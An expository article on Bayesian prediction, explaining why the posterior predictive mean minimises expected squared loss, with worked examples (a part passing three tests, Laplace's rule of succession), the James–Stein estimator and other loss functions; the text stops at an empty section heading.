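# Why the best prediction under squared loss is the posterior predictive mean, and how gradient descent can miss it

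## Hypotheses, posteriors and predictions

In Bayesian statistics, a person gives each candidate explanation a probability, then revises those probabilities as data arrive. People have used this method for prediction since Thomas Bayes worked out the chance of a next event from a record of past ones, in an essay read to the Royal Society in 1763, after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace later made the result widely known. The method gives a probability distribution over possible outcomes, but a forecaster often has to give a single number. The best number depends on the penalty for being wrong. When the penalty is the square of the error, the best number is the mean of that distribution, called the posterior predictive mean. Most machine-learning systems instead use an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust one model until it fits the data well, then predict with that model alone. Their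 predictions can differ from the posterior predictive mean, sometimes by a lot.

### A part that passes three tests

Suppose an engineer tests a part three times and it passes every time. How likely is it to fail the next test?

We assume that the part has a fixed but unknown failure rate $\theta$, so it fails each test with probability $\theta$ regardless of how the other tests went. Each value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is a **hypothesis**, meaning one setting of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). A hypothesis fixes a probability for every possible outcome. For example, $\theta = 0.3$ gives a 30% chance of failure and a 70% chance of a pass. For a neural network, a hypothesis is one setting of all its weights, of which there may be billions.

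The **prior** is the probability distribution over hypotheses before the data come in. A uniform prior on the failure rate has density 1 everywhere from 0 to 1, so $\theta$ is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9. (Since $\theta$ varies continuously, only ranges of values have positive probability. The density at a value is the probability per unit of length around it.)

The **likelihood** of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. A part with failure rate $\theta$ passes one test with probability $1-\theta$ and three in a row with probability $(1-\theta)^3$, which is 0.729 for $\theta = 0.1$, 0.125 for $\theta = 0.5$ and 0.001 for $\theta = 0.9$. Likelihoods are not probabilities of the hypotheses themselves, and they need not add up to 1.

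The **posterior** is the distribution over hypotheses after the data, and Bayes's rule gives it as prior times likelihood, rescaled so that the total is 1. With $D$ for the data,

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^3\,d\theta = \tfrac14,$$

so the posterior density is $4(1-\theta)^3$. It starts at 4 for a part that never fails and drops to 0.5 at $\theta = 0.5$. About 59% of the posterior probability lies on failure rates below 0.2, and about 6% on rates above 0.5. Three passes are decent evidence against a terrible part and fairly weak evidence for an excellent one.

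Now the prediction. If $\theta$ were known, the probability that the next test fails would just be $\theta$. It isn't, so the engineer takes every possible $\theta$ and weights it by its posterior density:

$$\int_0^1 \theta\cdot 4(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta = 4\left(\tfrac14 - \tfrac15\right) = 0.2.$$

The middle step comes from writing $\theta$ as $1-(1-\theta)$. With a uniform prior, a part that has never failed still has a one in five chance of failing next time.

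That number looks high to many people, but it can be found by counting. In *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt retell Bayes's own set-up, in which a ball rolls along a table and stops at a random point. Its distance from the left edge plays the role of $\theta$. More balls follow, and each one that stops to the left of the first counts as a failure. Three passes mean that three balls have stopped to its right. Every left-to-right order of these four balls and the next one was equally likely beforehand, so the next ball is equally likely to stop in any of the five places around and between the four already there. Only one of those places is to the left of the first ball, so the probability of a failure is one in five.

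### The rule for any record

With $k$ failures in $n$ tests the likelihood is $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, and under a uniform prior the posterior has the same shape. Statisticians call it a Beta distribution. Beta$(a,b)$ is the distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, so here the posterior is Beta$(k+1,\,n-k+1)$. Its mean and its mode (the value where the density is highest) are

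$$\text{mean} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}, \qquad \text{mode} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

The mean is Laplace's rule of succession, and the mode is simply the failure frequency in the data. The three-test posterior is Beta$(1,4)$.

*Exercise 3.7 Solution Example*, a worked answer to an exercise in Peter Hoff's textbook on Bayesian methods, gives an example with 2 failures in 15 trials. The posterior is Beta$(3,14)$, with mean 0.176 and mode 0.133. The mean is higher because the density has a long right tail, and the high failure rates in that tail count towards the average even though each is less probable than the mode. More data shrink the gap. With 200 failures in 1,500 trials, the mode is still 0.133 but the mean falls to 0.134.

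These predictions depend on the prior, and the uniform prior is a substantive choice. Laplace applied the rule to some 5,000 years of daily sunrises and got odds of roughly 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise again. Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt object that "the Sun always rises" deserved extra prior weight even in Laplace's day. Someone who knows almost nothing about a part might also reasonably choose a different prior. Jeffreys' prior, another standard expression of ignorance, puts more density near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. After three passes, it gives a predicted failure probability of 0.125 instead of 0.2.

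Real knowledge about the part changes the prediction much more. Lancaster University's *Week 3*, a set of lecture notes on Bayesian prediction, gives the general rule that a Beta$(p,q)$ prior and $y$ events in $n$ trials lead to a Beta$(p+y,\,q+n-y)$ posterior. If the part comes from a factory where about one in a hundred tests fails, Beta$(1,99)$ is a sensible prior, and three passes lower the predicted failure probability only from 1/100 to 1/103.

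### The posterior predictive distribution

The weighting in the three-test example works for any model. Write $x$ for the input, meaning whatever the forecaster knows about the new case (a test temperature, an image, a patient's age), and $y$ for the outcome to predict. The **posterior predictive distribution** is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D)\; d\theta.$$

The left side is the probability (or density) of outcome $y$ for input $x$ given the data $D$, and it doesn't depend on $\theta$. On the right side, $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the probability of $y$ under one hypothesis $\theta$, and $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the posterior density of that hypothesis. The integral adds up the product of the two over all hypotheses. With finitely many hypotheses, it is an ordinary sum.

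*Bayesian inference and prediction*, a University of Edinburgh course note, explains why $D$ is absent from the first factor on the right-hand side and $x$ from the second. Once the parameters are known, the old data add nothing to the prediction, and being asked for a prediction at $x$ gives no evidence about the parameters.

The first of these can fail, as a card puzzle in the same note shows. One card is white on one side and black on the other, a second is black on both sides, and a third is white on both. Somebody draws a card at random and puts it down with a random side up, and the visible side is black. The chance that the other side is white is 1/3, though many people answer 1/2 because two cards remain possible. Because the all-black card was certain to show black and the mixed card had only an even chance, the posterior is 2/3 for the all-black card and 1/3 for the mixed one, and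 the hidden side is white only on the mixed card. Predicting the hidden side requires knowing which side is showing as well as which card it is, so the data have to stay in the first factor. For separate tests of a part, or separate examples in a training set, the simpler formula is normally fine.

What matters most for the rest of the argument is the mean of this distribution. Call the mean outcome under one hypothesis $f_\theta(x)$; this is that hypothesis's **mean prediction**. For an outcome $y$ on a continuous scale, $f_\theta(x) = \int y\,p(y \mid x,\theta)\,dy$. Then

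$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, D] &= \int y \left(\int p(y \mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta\right) dy \\
&= \int \left(\int y\,p(y \mid x,\theta)\,dy\right) p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \\
&= \int f_\theta(x)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.
\end{aligned}$$

The only step that needs justification is the change in the order of integration between the first and second lines, which is valid as long as the average of $|y|$ is finite. The **posterior predictive mean** is therefore the posterior-weighted average of the hypotheses' mean predictions, so we can compute it without writing out the full distribution of $y$.

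In the parts example, let $y=1$ denote a failure and $y=0$ a pass, so the mean prediction of hypothesis $\theta$ is $\theta$ itself. The posterior predictive mean is the 0.2 from before.

### Estimating a parameter, predicting an outcome

Because of that coding, 0.2 is both the posterior mean of the part's failure rate, which is an estimate of a parameter, and the probability that the next test fails, which is a prediction about an outcome. These are different tasks, but they are easy to confuse because they have the same answer here.

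Yao (2024), in *Bayesian prediction and the likelihood principle*, points out that a Bayesian treats the parameter $\theta$ and the next data point alike, as unknown quantities, and works out the distribution of either one given the data. But we will eventually observe the next data point, and we will never observe $\theta$. According to Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, the view that probability properly concerns observable events, with parameters as an intermediate step between past events and future ones, goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

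Predicting from a single estimate of $\theta$ can give a different answer from averaging over the posterior when the quantity to predict is not simply $\theta$. For example, the chance that the next two tests both fail is $\theta^2$ under hypothesis $\theta$, and the posterior average of $\theta^2$ is 1/15, or about 0.067. Squaring the estimated failure rate of 0.2 gives 0.04, which is 40% too low. Taking the tests in turn also gives the correct answer. The first fails with probability 1/5. If it does, the record becomes one failure in four tests, and the rule of succession gives 2/6 for the second, so the probability that both fail is 1/5 × 2/6 = 1/15. Using a fixed rate of 0.2 for both tests leaves out this update, even though the first failure is evidence of a higher failure rate. Fortini and Petrone describe this dependence in general, where each test gives information about the others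 even if the tests don't affect one another physically.

The posterior predictive mean is the average of the networks' predictions over the posterior. The network built from the average weights usually gives a different prediction, because a neural network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights.

### Loss

To choose one number, a forecaster needs a **loss**, a rule that assigns a penalty to each pair of prediction and outcome. The **squared loss** is $(\hat y - y)^2$, where $\hat y$ is the prediction and $y$ is the outcome. It gives the same penalty to a guess that is two too high as to one that is two too low. Other losses suit other purposes. The Edinburgh note gives the example of a baker guessing tomorrow's bread sales, for whom a leftover loaf and a customer sent away may cost very different amounts.

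Since the outcome is unknown, the forecaster compares predictions by their **expected loss**, the average penalty over the posterior predictive distribution:

$$\int (\hat y - y)^2\, p(y \mid x, D)\,dy.$$

For the part, predicting 0.1 gives a squared loss of 0.81 if the test fails and 0.01 if it passes. The expected loss is $0.2 \times 0.81 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.17$. Computing the expected loss under each hypothesis and averaging with posterior weights also gives 0.17 because, as *Utility, Risk, and Decision Theory* (2025) notes, this only changes the order of integration. Some predictions have a lower expected loss, and the posterior predictive mean has the lowest.

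### Fitting by gradient descent

Averaging over every hypothesis is easy with one parameter and a Beta distribution. With millions of parameters nobody can do the integral exactly, and the usual practice is to search for one good hypothesis. The search uses a **training loss**, a number that measures how badly a given hypothesis fits the data, often with a term for the prior added. (It is a different thing from the loss in the last few paragraphs, which scores a prediction once the outcome is known.)

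**Gradient descent**, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces to Cauchy in 1847, starts from some initial setting of the parameters, computes the slope of the training loss there, takes a small step downhill, and repeats:

$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} - \lambda\,\nabla L(\theta_{t-1}).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient (its slope with respect to each parameter), and $\lambda$ is the learning rate, which scales each step.

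For a record of 2 failures in 15 tests, let the training loss be minus the logarithm of the posterior density, so that the loss is lowest where the density is highest. Up to a constant, the loss is $-2\ln\theta - 13\ln(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the failure rate. Starting from $\theta = 0.5$ with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent moves to 0.28, 0.171, 0.131, 0.134 and 0.133, where it settles. With a learning rate of 0.03, the first step would land on −0.16, but a failure rate can't be negative. Even when the steps are small, each one depends only on the slope at the current point, so if the loss has several local minima, the starting point can determine where the descent ends.

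The loss in this example has only one minimum, and gradient descent ends there, at the posterior mode, 0.133. The average over all the hypotheses, computed from the same posterior, is 0.176. A forecaster scored by squared error has to choose between reporting the average of what all the hypotheses predict and reporting the prediction of one.

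## Deriving the best prediction under squared loss

For the part that passed three tests, the expected squared loss is 0.20 for a prediction of 0, 0.17 for a prediction of 0.1 or 0.3, and 0.16 for a prediction of 0.2, the posterior predictive mean. No other number does better, and a few lines of algebra prove that the posterior predictive mean is the best prediction under squared loss for any model and any data.

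### Two proofs

Fix the input $x$ and the data $D$. Let $a$ be the number the forecaster reports, and let $m = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x, D]$ be the posterior predictive mean. Multiplying out the square gives the expected loss as

$$R(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[(a-y)^2 \mid x, D\big] = a^2 - 2a\,m + \mathbb{E}[y^2 \mid x, D].$$

The outcome $y$ is uncertain but $a$ is not, so $a$ comes outside the average. What remains is a quadratic in $a$, with derivative

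$$R'(a) = 2a - 2m,$$

which is zero at $a = m$ and nowhere else. The second derivative is 2, which is positive, so $m$ is the minimum. For the part, $R(a) = a^2 - 0.4a + 0.2$, and the slope $2a - 0.4$ vanishes at 0.2. The same calculation with $\theta$ in place of $y$ proves that the posterior mean is the best estimate of a parameter, which is the version in *Decision Theory and Bayes-Optimal Estimators*, a blog post on Bayesian estimation.

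Completing the square reaches the same answer without calculus. Write the error as $a - y = (a-m) + (m-y)$ and square it:

$$(a-y)^2 = (a-m)^2 + 2(a-m)(m-y) + (m-y)^2.$$

Now average over $y$. The factor $a-m$ is a fixed number and the average of $m-y$ is zero, so the middle term vanishes and

$$R(a) = (a-m)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, D).$$

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the expected loss is smallest when $(a-m)^2$ is zero, that is, when $a = m$. Predicting a value $c$ away from the mean raises the expected loss by exactly $c^2$, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the part, a prediction of 0.1 is 0.1 too low, so its expected loss is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. When the outcome is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, the argument applies to each number separately.

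### Where the remaining error comes from

Even the best prediction has an expected loss of 0.16. Some of this comes from chance in the test itself and some from the engineer's ignorance of the failure rate, and the same algebra separates them. Under one hypothesis $\theta$, the outcome scatters around that hypothesis's mean prediction $f_\theta(x)$ with a variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$, the noise variance. Completing the square under that hypothesis alone gives

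$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-y)^2 \mid x, \theta\big] = \sigma^2_\theta(x) + \big(a - f_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

Then average over the posterior. Since $m$ is the posterior average of $f_\theta(x)$, completing the square once more splits the average of $(a - f_\theta(x))^2$ into a variance and a squared distance:

$$R(a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\sigma^2_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{average noise variance}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big[f_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance of the predictions}} + \underbrace{(a-m)^2}_{\text{distance from the mean}}.$$

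If the part's failure rate is $\theta$, the noise variance is $\theta(1-\theta)$, whose posterior average is $0.2 - 1/15 = 0.133$. The posterior variance of $\theta$ is $1/15 - 0.2^2 = 0.027$. These add up to an expected squared error of 0.16. On average, five sixths of that error would remain even if the engineer learned the failure rate exactly.

The **excess error** is the expected squared error minus the average noise variance, so it equals the posterior variance of the predictions plus $(a-m)^2$. At a given input, its lowest possible value is the posterior variance, which only more data or better prior knowledge can reduce.

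### What the proofs assume

This derivation requires the outcome to have a finite variance. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, notes that the mean is the unique minimizer of expected squared error only for distributions with a finite second moment. Some heavy-tailed quantities have a finite mean but an infinite variance. Every prediction then has an infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't be used to compare predictions.

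The forecaster must also be free to report any number. *Decision Theory and Bayes-Optimal Estimators* gives the example of a sample that belongs to class −1 or class 1, where the mean falls in between and matches neither class. If only some answers are allowed, the best one under squared loss is the one closest to the mean, because $a$ appears in the decomposition only in $(a-m)^2$. An engineer who has to answer 0 or 1 for the part should answer 0.

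The proofs also take the posterior as given, although it depends on a chosen prior and likelihood. *Decision Theory and Bayes-Optimal Estimators* acknowledges that the process that produced the data probably doesn't match anyone's model. The algebra shows only that the posterior predictive mean minimizes expected squared loss under the given posterior. If every hypothesis under consideration is wrong, the actual error can be larger than the calculated one, and another prediction may have lower error than the mean.

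### Three hypotheses that disagree

Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most probable one predicts 10, and the other two both predict 0. The posterior predictive mean is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, and the posterior variance of the predictions is

$$0.4\,(10-4)^2 + 0.6\,(0-4)^2 = 14.4 + 9.6 = 24.$$

The excess error of any other report is 24 plus its squared distance from 4.

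| Report | Squared distance from 4 | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| The mean, 4 | 0 | 24 |
| 0 | 16 | 40 |
| The prediction of one random posterior draw | 24 on average | 48 |
| The most probable hypothesis's prediction, 10 | 36 | 60 |

The most probable hypothesis gives the worst prediction in the table, because the other two both predict 0 and have a combined probability of 0.6. A forecaster who has to adopt a single hypothesis would do better with one of the less probable ones, since their prediction is closer to the mean. Even picking a hypothesis at random is better here than picking the most probable one, though that depends on the numbers. If the other two hypotheses had predicted 0 and 20, the mean would have been 10, which is what the most probable hypothesis predicts.

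How much this matters depends on the noise. With an average noise variance of 100, the total expected squared error is 124 for the mean and 160 for the most probable hypothesis, which is 29% higher. On noisy data, a large difference in excess error may look small in the total error.

### How many draws are enough

A posterior draw is one hypothesis picked at random with its posterior probability. In the table its excess error is 48, exactly twice the optimum, and the factor of two holds in general. Let $V$ be the posterior variance of the predictions. The prediction of a random draw has mean $m$ and variance $V$, so its squared distance from $m$ is $V$ on average, and its excess error is $V + V$. If the forecaster averages the predictions of $S$ independent draws, the variance of that average is $V/S$, and

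$$\text{excess error} = V + \frac{V}{S} = \Big(1 + \frac1S\Big)V.$$

In the three-hypothesis example, averaging two draws gives an expected excess error of 36, four draws give 30 and ten give 26.4. Averaging ten draws always brings the expected excess error within 10% of the optimum, whether the model has three hypotheses or a billion parameters. With a large model, it is hard to get genuine, independent draws from the posterior.

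If the prior and likelihood are correct, the truth behaves like another draw from the posterior, independent of the guess. The squared gap between two independent draws averages $2V$, which also explains the factor of two. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove that, when recovering a hidden matching from noisy data, the minimum mean squared error is exactly half the expected error of a posterior sample.

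The same factor of two appears in long-range weather forecasts. Beyond about two weeks, a simulated day of weather has almost no connection with the actual day and amounts to a random draw from the climate, so the long-run climatological average is a better forecast. According to a forecasting guide from ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the root-mean-square error of a forecast model eventually levels off 41% above that of the climatological average, so its mean squared error is about twice as large.

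The rule can also test whether samples behave like posterior draws. Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter (2022), in *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems*, trained a network to produce many plausible images from one incomplete MRI scan, using a training method that rewards variation among the images. If the images vary too little, averaging several of them barely reduces the error, and if they vary too much, averaging reduces it by more than it should. For true posterior samples, the squared error of an average of $P$ images is $(P+1)/P$ times the minimum, so they compared the error of the average with that of a single image and adjusted the weight on the reward until the ratio matched this formula. Averaging very many samples instead of using one should reduce the squared error by 3 dB.

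Forecasters who run an ensemble of simulations use a similar check. In a perfect and large ensemble, the members' mean squared distance from the ensemble mean (the squared spread) equals the mean's squared error, as ECMWF's *ensemble prediction pedagogical perspective* explains. With $N$ members, the expected ratio of squared error to squared spread is $(N+1)/N$. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, includes this factor in its spread-to-error score. With 50 members, the correction to the root-mean-square error is only about 1%.

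None of this automatically applies to models that have been trained several times. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), which studies ensembles of neural networks that predict river flow, splits each network's error into a part $b$ shared by all the networks and a part that varies with the random seed, with variance $\sigma_\delta^2$. Averaging $M$ networks leaves a squared error of $b^2 + \sigma_\delta^2/M$, so adding networks cannot remove $b$. The disagreement between networks can't be used to estimate $b$ either, because $b$ cancels when one network's output is subtracted from another's.

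When outcomes are noisy, a forecaster can estimate $m$ by simulating one outcome $y$ from each posterior draw and averaging the outcomes, or by averaging the mean predictions $f_\theta(x)$ directly. Both averages converge on $m$, but the simulated outcomes include the noise. If the noise has average variance $N$, the average of $S$ simulated outcomes has variance $(V+N)/S$, while the average of $S$ mean predictions has variance $V/S$. With $V = 24$, $N = 100$ and ten draws, adding $V$ to these variances gives excess errors of 36.4 and 26.4. *Estimation error*, a page in the guide to the statistical software Stan, recommends averaging the mean predictions for this reason.

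### Averaging predictions and averaging parameters

The posterior predictive mean averages the models' predictions rather than their parameters. A single model with the average parameter takes less storage and compute, but its predictions can be much worse. For example, suppose a model has one parameter with $f_\theta = \theta^2$, and the posterior puts probability one half on $\theta = 1$ and one half on $\theta = -1$. Both hypotheses predict 1, so the average prediction is 1 and its excess error is zero. The average parameter is 0, which has zero posterior probability, and it predicts 0, for an excess error of 1.

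Neural networks with tanh hidden units have this symmetry. Flipping the sign of every weight into and out of one unit leaves the network's output unchanged, because the two sign changes cancel. Averaging the original weights with the flipped ones sets that unit's weights to zero, so the unit no longer affects the output.

For a model that is linear in its parameters, averaging the predictions gives the same result as predicting with the average parameters. If $f = \alpha + \beta x$, the average prediction over posterior draws is the average $\alpha$ plus the average $\beta$ times $x$, and Stan's guide uses this simplification for linear regression. The simplification fails for logistic regression, the standard model for a yes/no outcome in medicine. That model adds up a patient's risk factors into a score $\eta$ and converts the score into a probability $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. Suppose a patient's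 score is equally likely to be 0 or −4 under the posterior. The probabilities are 50% and 1.8%, which average to 25.9%. The average score is −2, which converts to 11.9%, less than half the average probability.

Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, compared two ways of computing predictions from clinical risk models. The usual way is to plug one fitted set of coefficients into the formula. The other is to average the predictions over a normal posterior around those coefficients, which moves every prediction towards 50%, especially for patients whose risk is estimated less precisely. In their simulations with small to medium samples, averaging improved clinical usefulness as much as a noticeably bigger sample did, without requiring any new patients.

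### Best on average, and over what

The posterior predictive mean is the best prediction given the observed data, but it need not be the best method for every possible truth. Statisticians compare methods by their **risk**, which is the expected loss of a method when a particular $\theta$ is true, averaged over the data sets that this $\theta$ would produce.

The rule of succession makes a good test case. With three tests, it reports $(k+1)/5$ after $k$ failures. The failure frequency would report $k/3$. Measuring the risk as excess error, a short calculation with the binomial distribution gives

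$$\text{rule of succession: } \frac{1-\theta+\theta^2}{25}, \qquad \text{frequency: } \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{3}.$$

At $\theta = 0.5$ the risk is 0.030 for the rule of succession and 0.083 for the frequency. At $\theta = 0.01$ the risks are 0.040 and 0.003. The rule of succession is worse there by a factor of twelve because it predicts a failure probability of at least 20% for a part that almost never fails. The frequency has lower risk for all failure rates below about 0.12 or above about 0.88. Averaged over the uniform prior, the risks are 1/30 for the rule of succession and 1/18 for the frequency. The rule of succession minimizes this average, but an engineer who buys from a good factory is right to want a different prior.

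No rule can have the lowest risk for every truth. *Understanding Stein's paradox* (2021) gives the example of guessing the mean of a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 from one sample. Guessing the sample itself has a risk of 1. Ignoring the sample and always guessing 7 has a lower risk whenever the true mean lies between 6 and 8.

The **Bayesian risk** averages a rule's risk over the prior, and so over every combination of truth and data. It is not obvious that minimising the loss separately for each data set also minimises this grand average, but it does. Gopalan, in *Admissibility of a posterior predictive decision rule*, writes the grand average as

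$$\int \left( \int L\big(\hat y(D), y\big)\, p(y \mid D)\, dy \right) p(D)\, dD,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\hat y(D)$ is what the rule reports after data $D$. The weights $p(D)$ are never negative and the report after one data set places no constraint on the report after another. So the way to make the total as small as possible is to make the inner integral as small as possible for each $D$.

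This is also why researchers use the posterior mean as a benchmark in simulations, where they choose how the data are generated. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, generate data from a "teacher" network with random weights. An ideal "student" is given the distribution of the weights and the noise level, but not the weights themselves, and predicts the posterior mean of the teacher's output. No training method can have a lower average squared error on this problem, so the ideal student's error is the lower limit to compare with a trained network's error.

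#### Admissibility

A prediction rule is **admissible** if no other rule has a risk at least as low for every truth and strictly lower for some truth. This definition doesn't involve averaging over a prior. Gopalan proves that a rule with the lowest Bayesian risk is admissible, which covers the posterior predictive mean under squared loss. The proof assumes that the prior is proper (its total probability is 1), that it has positive density at every parameter value, and that risks vary continuously with $\theta$. If another rule were never worse and were strictly better at some value $\theta^*$, then by continuity it would also be better in a small region around $\theta^*$. The prior gives that region positive probability, so the other rule's average risk over the prior would be strictly lower, which contradicts the assumption that the Bayesian rule had the lowest average.

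Admissibility is a weak requirement, though some very natural rules fail it. Always estimating 7 is admissible, because any rule that matches its risk when the true mean is 7 must have zero risk there, and so must also always estimate 7.

#### The James–Stein estimator

The best-known failure concerns **unbiased** estimates, the ones whose average over repeated data sets equals the truth. Suppose $z$ is one observation of $d$ unknown means $\mu$ at once, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The estimate $z$ is unbiased, and its risk, the expected squared distance from $\mu$, is $d$ for every $\mu$. The James–Stein estimator shrinks the observation towards zero:

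$$\hat\mu = \Big(1 - \frac{d-2}{|z|^2}\Big) z.$$

To see why it helps, replace $d-2$ with a constant $c$ and expand the expected squared error:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left|z - \frac{c\,z}{|z|^2} - \mu\right|^2 &= d - 2c\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(z-\mu)\cdot z}{|z|^2}\right] + c^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|z|^2}\right] \\
&= d - \big(2c(d-2) - c^2\big)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|z|^2}\right].
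\end{aligned}$$

Integrating the middle term by parts against the Gaussian density gives the second line. The bracket is largest at $c = d-2$, where it equals $(d-2)^2$. In three or more dimensions, the estimator's risk is therefore below $d$ for every true $\mu$, so the unbiased estimate is inadmissible. When there are ten means, all zero, the risk falls from 10 to 2. When the means are very far from zero, the gain is tiny but still positive.

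This doesn't contradict Gopalan's theorem, because $z$ is the posterior mean only under a uniform prior over an infinite space, which is improper. Under a proper Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ for each component, the posterior mean is $\frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2}\,z$, which is admissible and biased towards the prior mean. Under this prior, $(d-2)/|z|^2$ averages exactly $1/(1+\tau^2)$, so the James–Stein formula shrinks $z$ in much the same way, with a shrinkage factor estimated from the data. The rule of succession is also biased, and pulls every estimate towards one half.

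The James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible. When $|z|^2$ is below $d-2$, its shrinkage factor is negative and the estimate points in the opposite direction from $z$, so replacing negative factors with zero improves it. According to *Understanding Stein's paradox*, the improved version is also inadmissible, because an admissible rule must be a Bayesian rule or a limit of such rules. Those are smooth functions of the data, while the improved version has a kink where its factor reaches zero.

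### Other losses that lead to the mean

For a yes/no outcome $y$, coded as 1 or 0, the squared loss of a reported probability $q$ is called the **Brier score**, $(q-y)^2$. The mean of $y$ is the probability that it equals 1, so a forecaster minimizes the expected Brier score by honestly reporting the posterior predictive probability, which is 0.2 for the part. Reporting a probability that is $c$ higher or lower raises the expected score by $c^2$.

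A wide family of losses shares this property. Take a convex function $\varphi$, one whose graph curves upwards. The **Bregman loss** of reporting $a$ when the outcome is $y$ is the height of the graph at $y$ above its tangent line at $a$:

$$L(a,y) = \varphi(y) - \varphi(a) - \varphi'(a)\,(y-a).$$

With $\varphi(y) = y^2$ this is the squared loss. The expected loss of reporting $a$ exceeds that of reporting $m$ by

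$$\mathbb{E}[L(a,y)] - \mathbb{E}[L(m,y)] = \varphi(m) - \varphi(a) - \varphi'(a)(m-a) = L(a,m),$$

which is never negative, because a convex graph never dips below its tangent. (The term $\varphi(y)$ cancels, and every other $y$ enters only through its mean.) When $\varphi$ is strictly convex, $a = m$ is the only minimum.

Leonard Savage proved the converse in 1971. As Gneiting recounts, under mild smoothness conditions, the mean is the best report for all distributions on a bounded range only if the loss is a Bregman loss. Savage also showed that, up to a constant multiplier, squared loss is the only symmetric Bregman loss and the only one that depends on the error $a-y$ alone. Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the conditional expectation to be the best prediction of one random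 variable from another.

A loss can penalize overestimates and underestimates unequally and still make the mean the best prediction. One example, for a positive outcome $y$ and prediction $a$, is $y/a - \ln(y/a) - 1$, a Bregman loss that economists use for volatility forecasts. When the outcome is 1, the loss is 0.31 for a prediction of 0.5 but only 0.19 for a prediction of 2.

### Losses that lead elsewhere

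Under **absolute loss**, $|a-y|$, the best prediction is the median. Raising the prediction slightly increases the loss when the outcome is below it and reduces the loss by the same amount when the outcome is above it. These effects balance when each side has probability one half. If the three hypotheses above are noise-free, the outcome is 0 with probability 0.6, so the best prediction under absolute loss is 0 instead of 4.

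Scoring with the wrong loss can reverse a ranking. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and reported its true mean every day. A pessimist reported 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster won under squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but under absolute error the pessimist came out very slightly ahead, 0.96 to 0.97. An informed forecaster who reported the median, which for this process is 0.455 times the mean, scored 0.86. Stan's guide draws the matching lesson for estimation, that posterior means minimise expected squared error and medians expected absolute error, and the mode does neither. (The mode belongs to a loss that charges the same for every miss, however small.)

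Under log loss, the forecaster reports a whole distribution $q$ and incurs a loss of $-\ln q(y)$ when the outcome is $y$. If the forecaster believes $p$, the expected loss from reporting $q$ exceeds that from reporting $p$ by $\int p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy$, which is positive unless $q = p$. The best report is therefore the full posterior predictive distribution, not just its mean.

For a yes/no outcome the distribution is a single probability, so log loss and the Brier score have the same best report. They can penalize a bad report very differently, though. If the right probability of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, reporting zero raises the expected Brier score by one millionth and makes the expected log loss infinite. A low average squared error is therefore weak evidence that the predicted probabilities of rare disasters are accurate. *Scoring Rules*, a set of notes on forecasting, points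 out that the logarithmic rule is more sensitive at small probabilities and that this may be a merit or a fault, depending on what the organiser wants to reward.

#### Unequal costs

Suppose a baker has to guess tomorrow's bread sales, and a leftover loaf costs 1 while a customer sent away costs 3. Baking one more loaf is worthwhile as long as three times the chance of selling it exceeds the chance of throwing it away. The baker should stop where the chance that demand is lower reaches three quarters, which is the 75th percentile rather than the median. Gneiting gives the general loss for this, a V shape with unequal arms, and the best report under it is the corresponding percentile.

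The mean is also useful for a yes/no decision where one error is worse than the other, but the decision-maker has to compare it with a threshold. Sadatsafavi and Riley consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient with risk $\pi$. Let $h$ be the harm of treating someone who doesn't need it and $b$ the benefit of treating someone who does. The expected gain from treating is $b\pi - h(1-\pi)$. This is linear in $\pi$, so averaging over the uncertainty about $\pi$ replaces it with its posterior mean, and the doctor should treat if that mean is at least $h/(b+h)$. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%. The patient whose score was equally likely to be 0 or −4 has a mean risk of 25.9% and should be treated, but the plug-in figure of 11.9% would have led the doctor to withhold treatment.

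#### Impossible values in between

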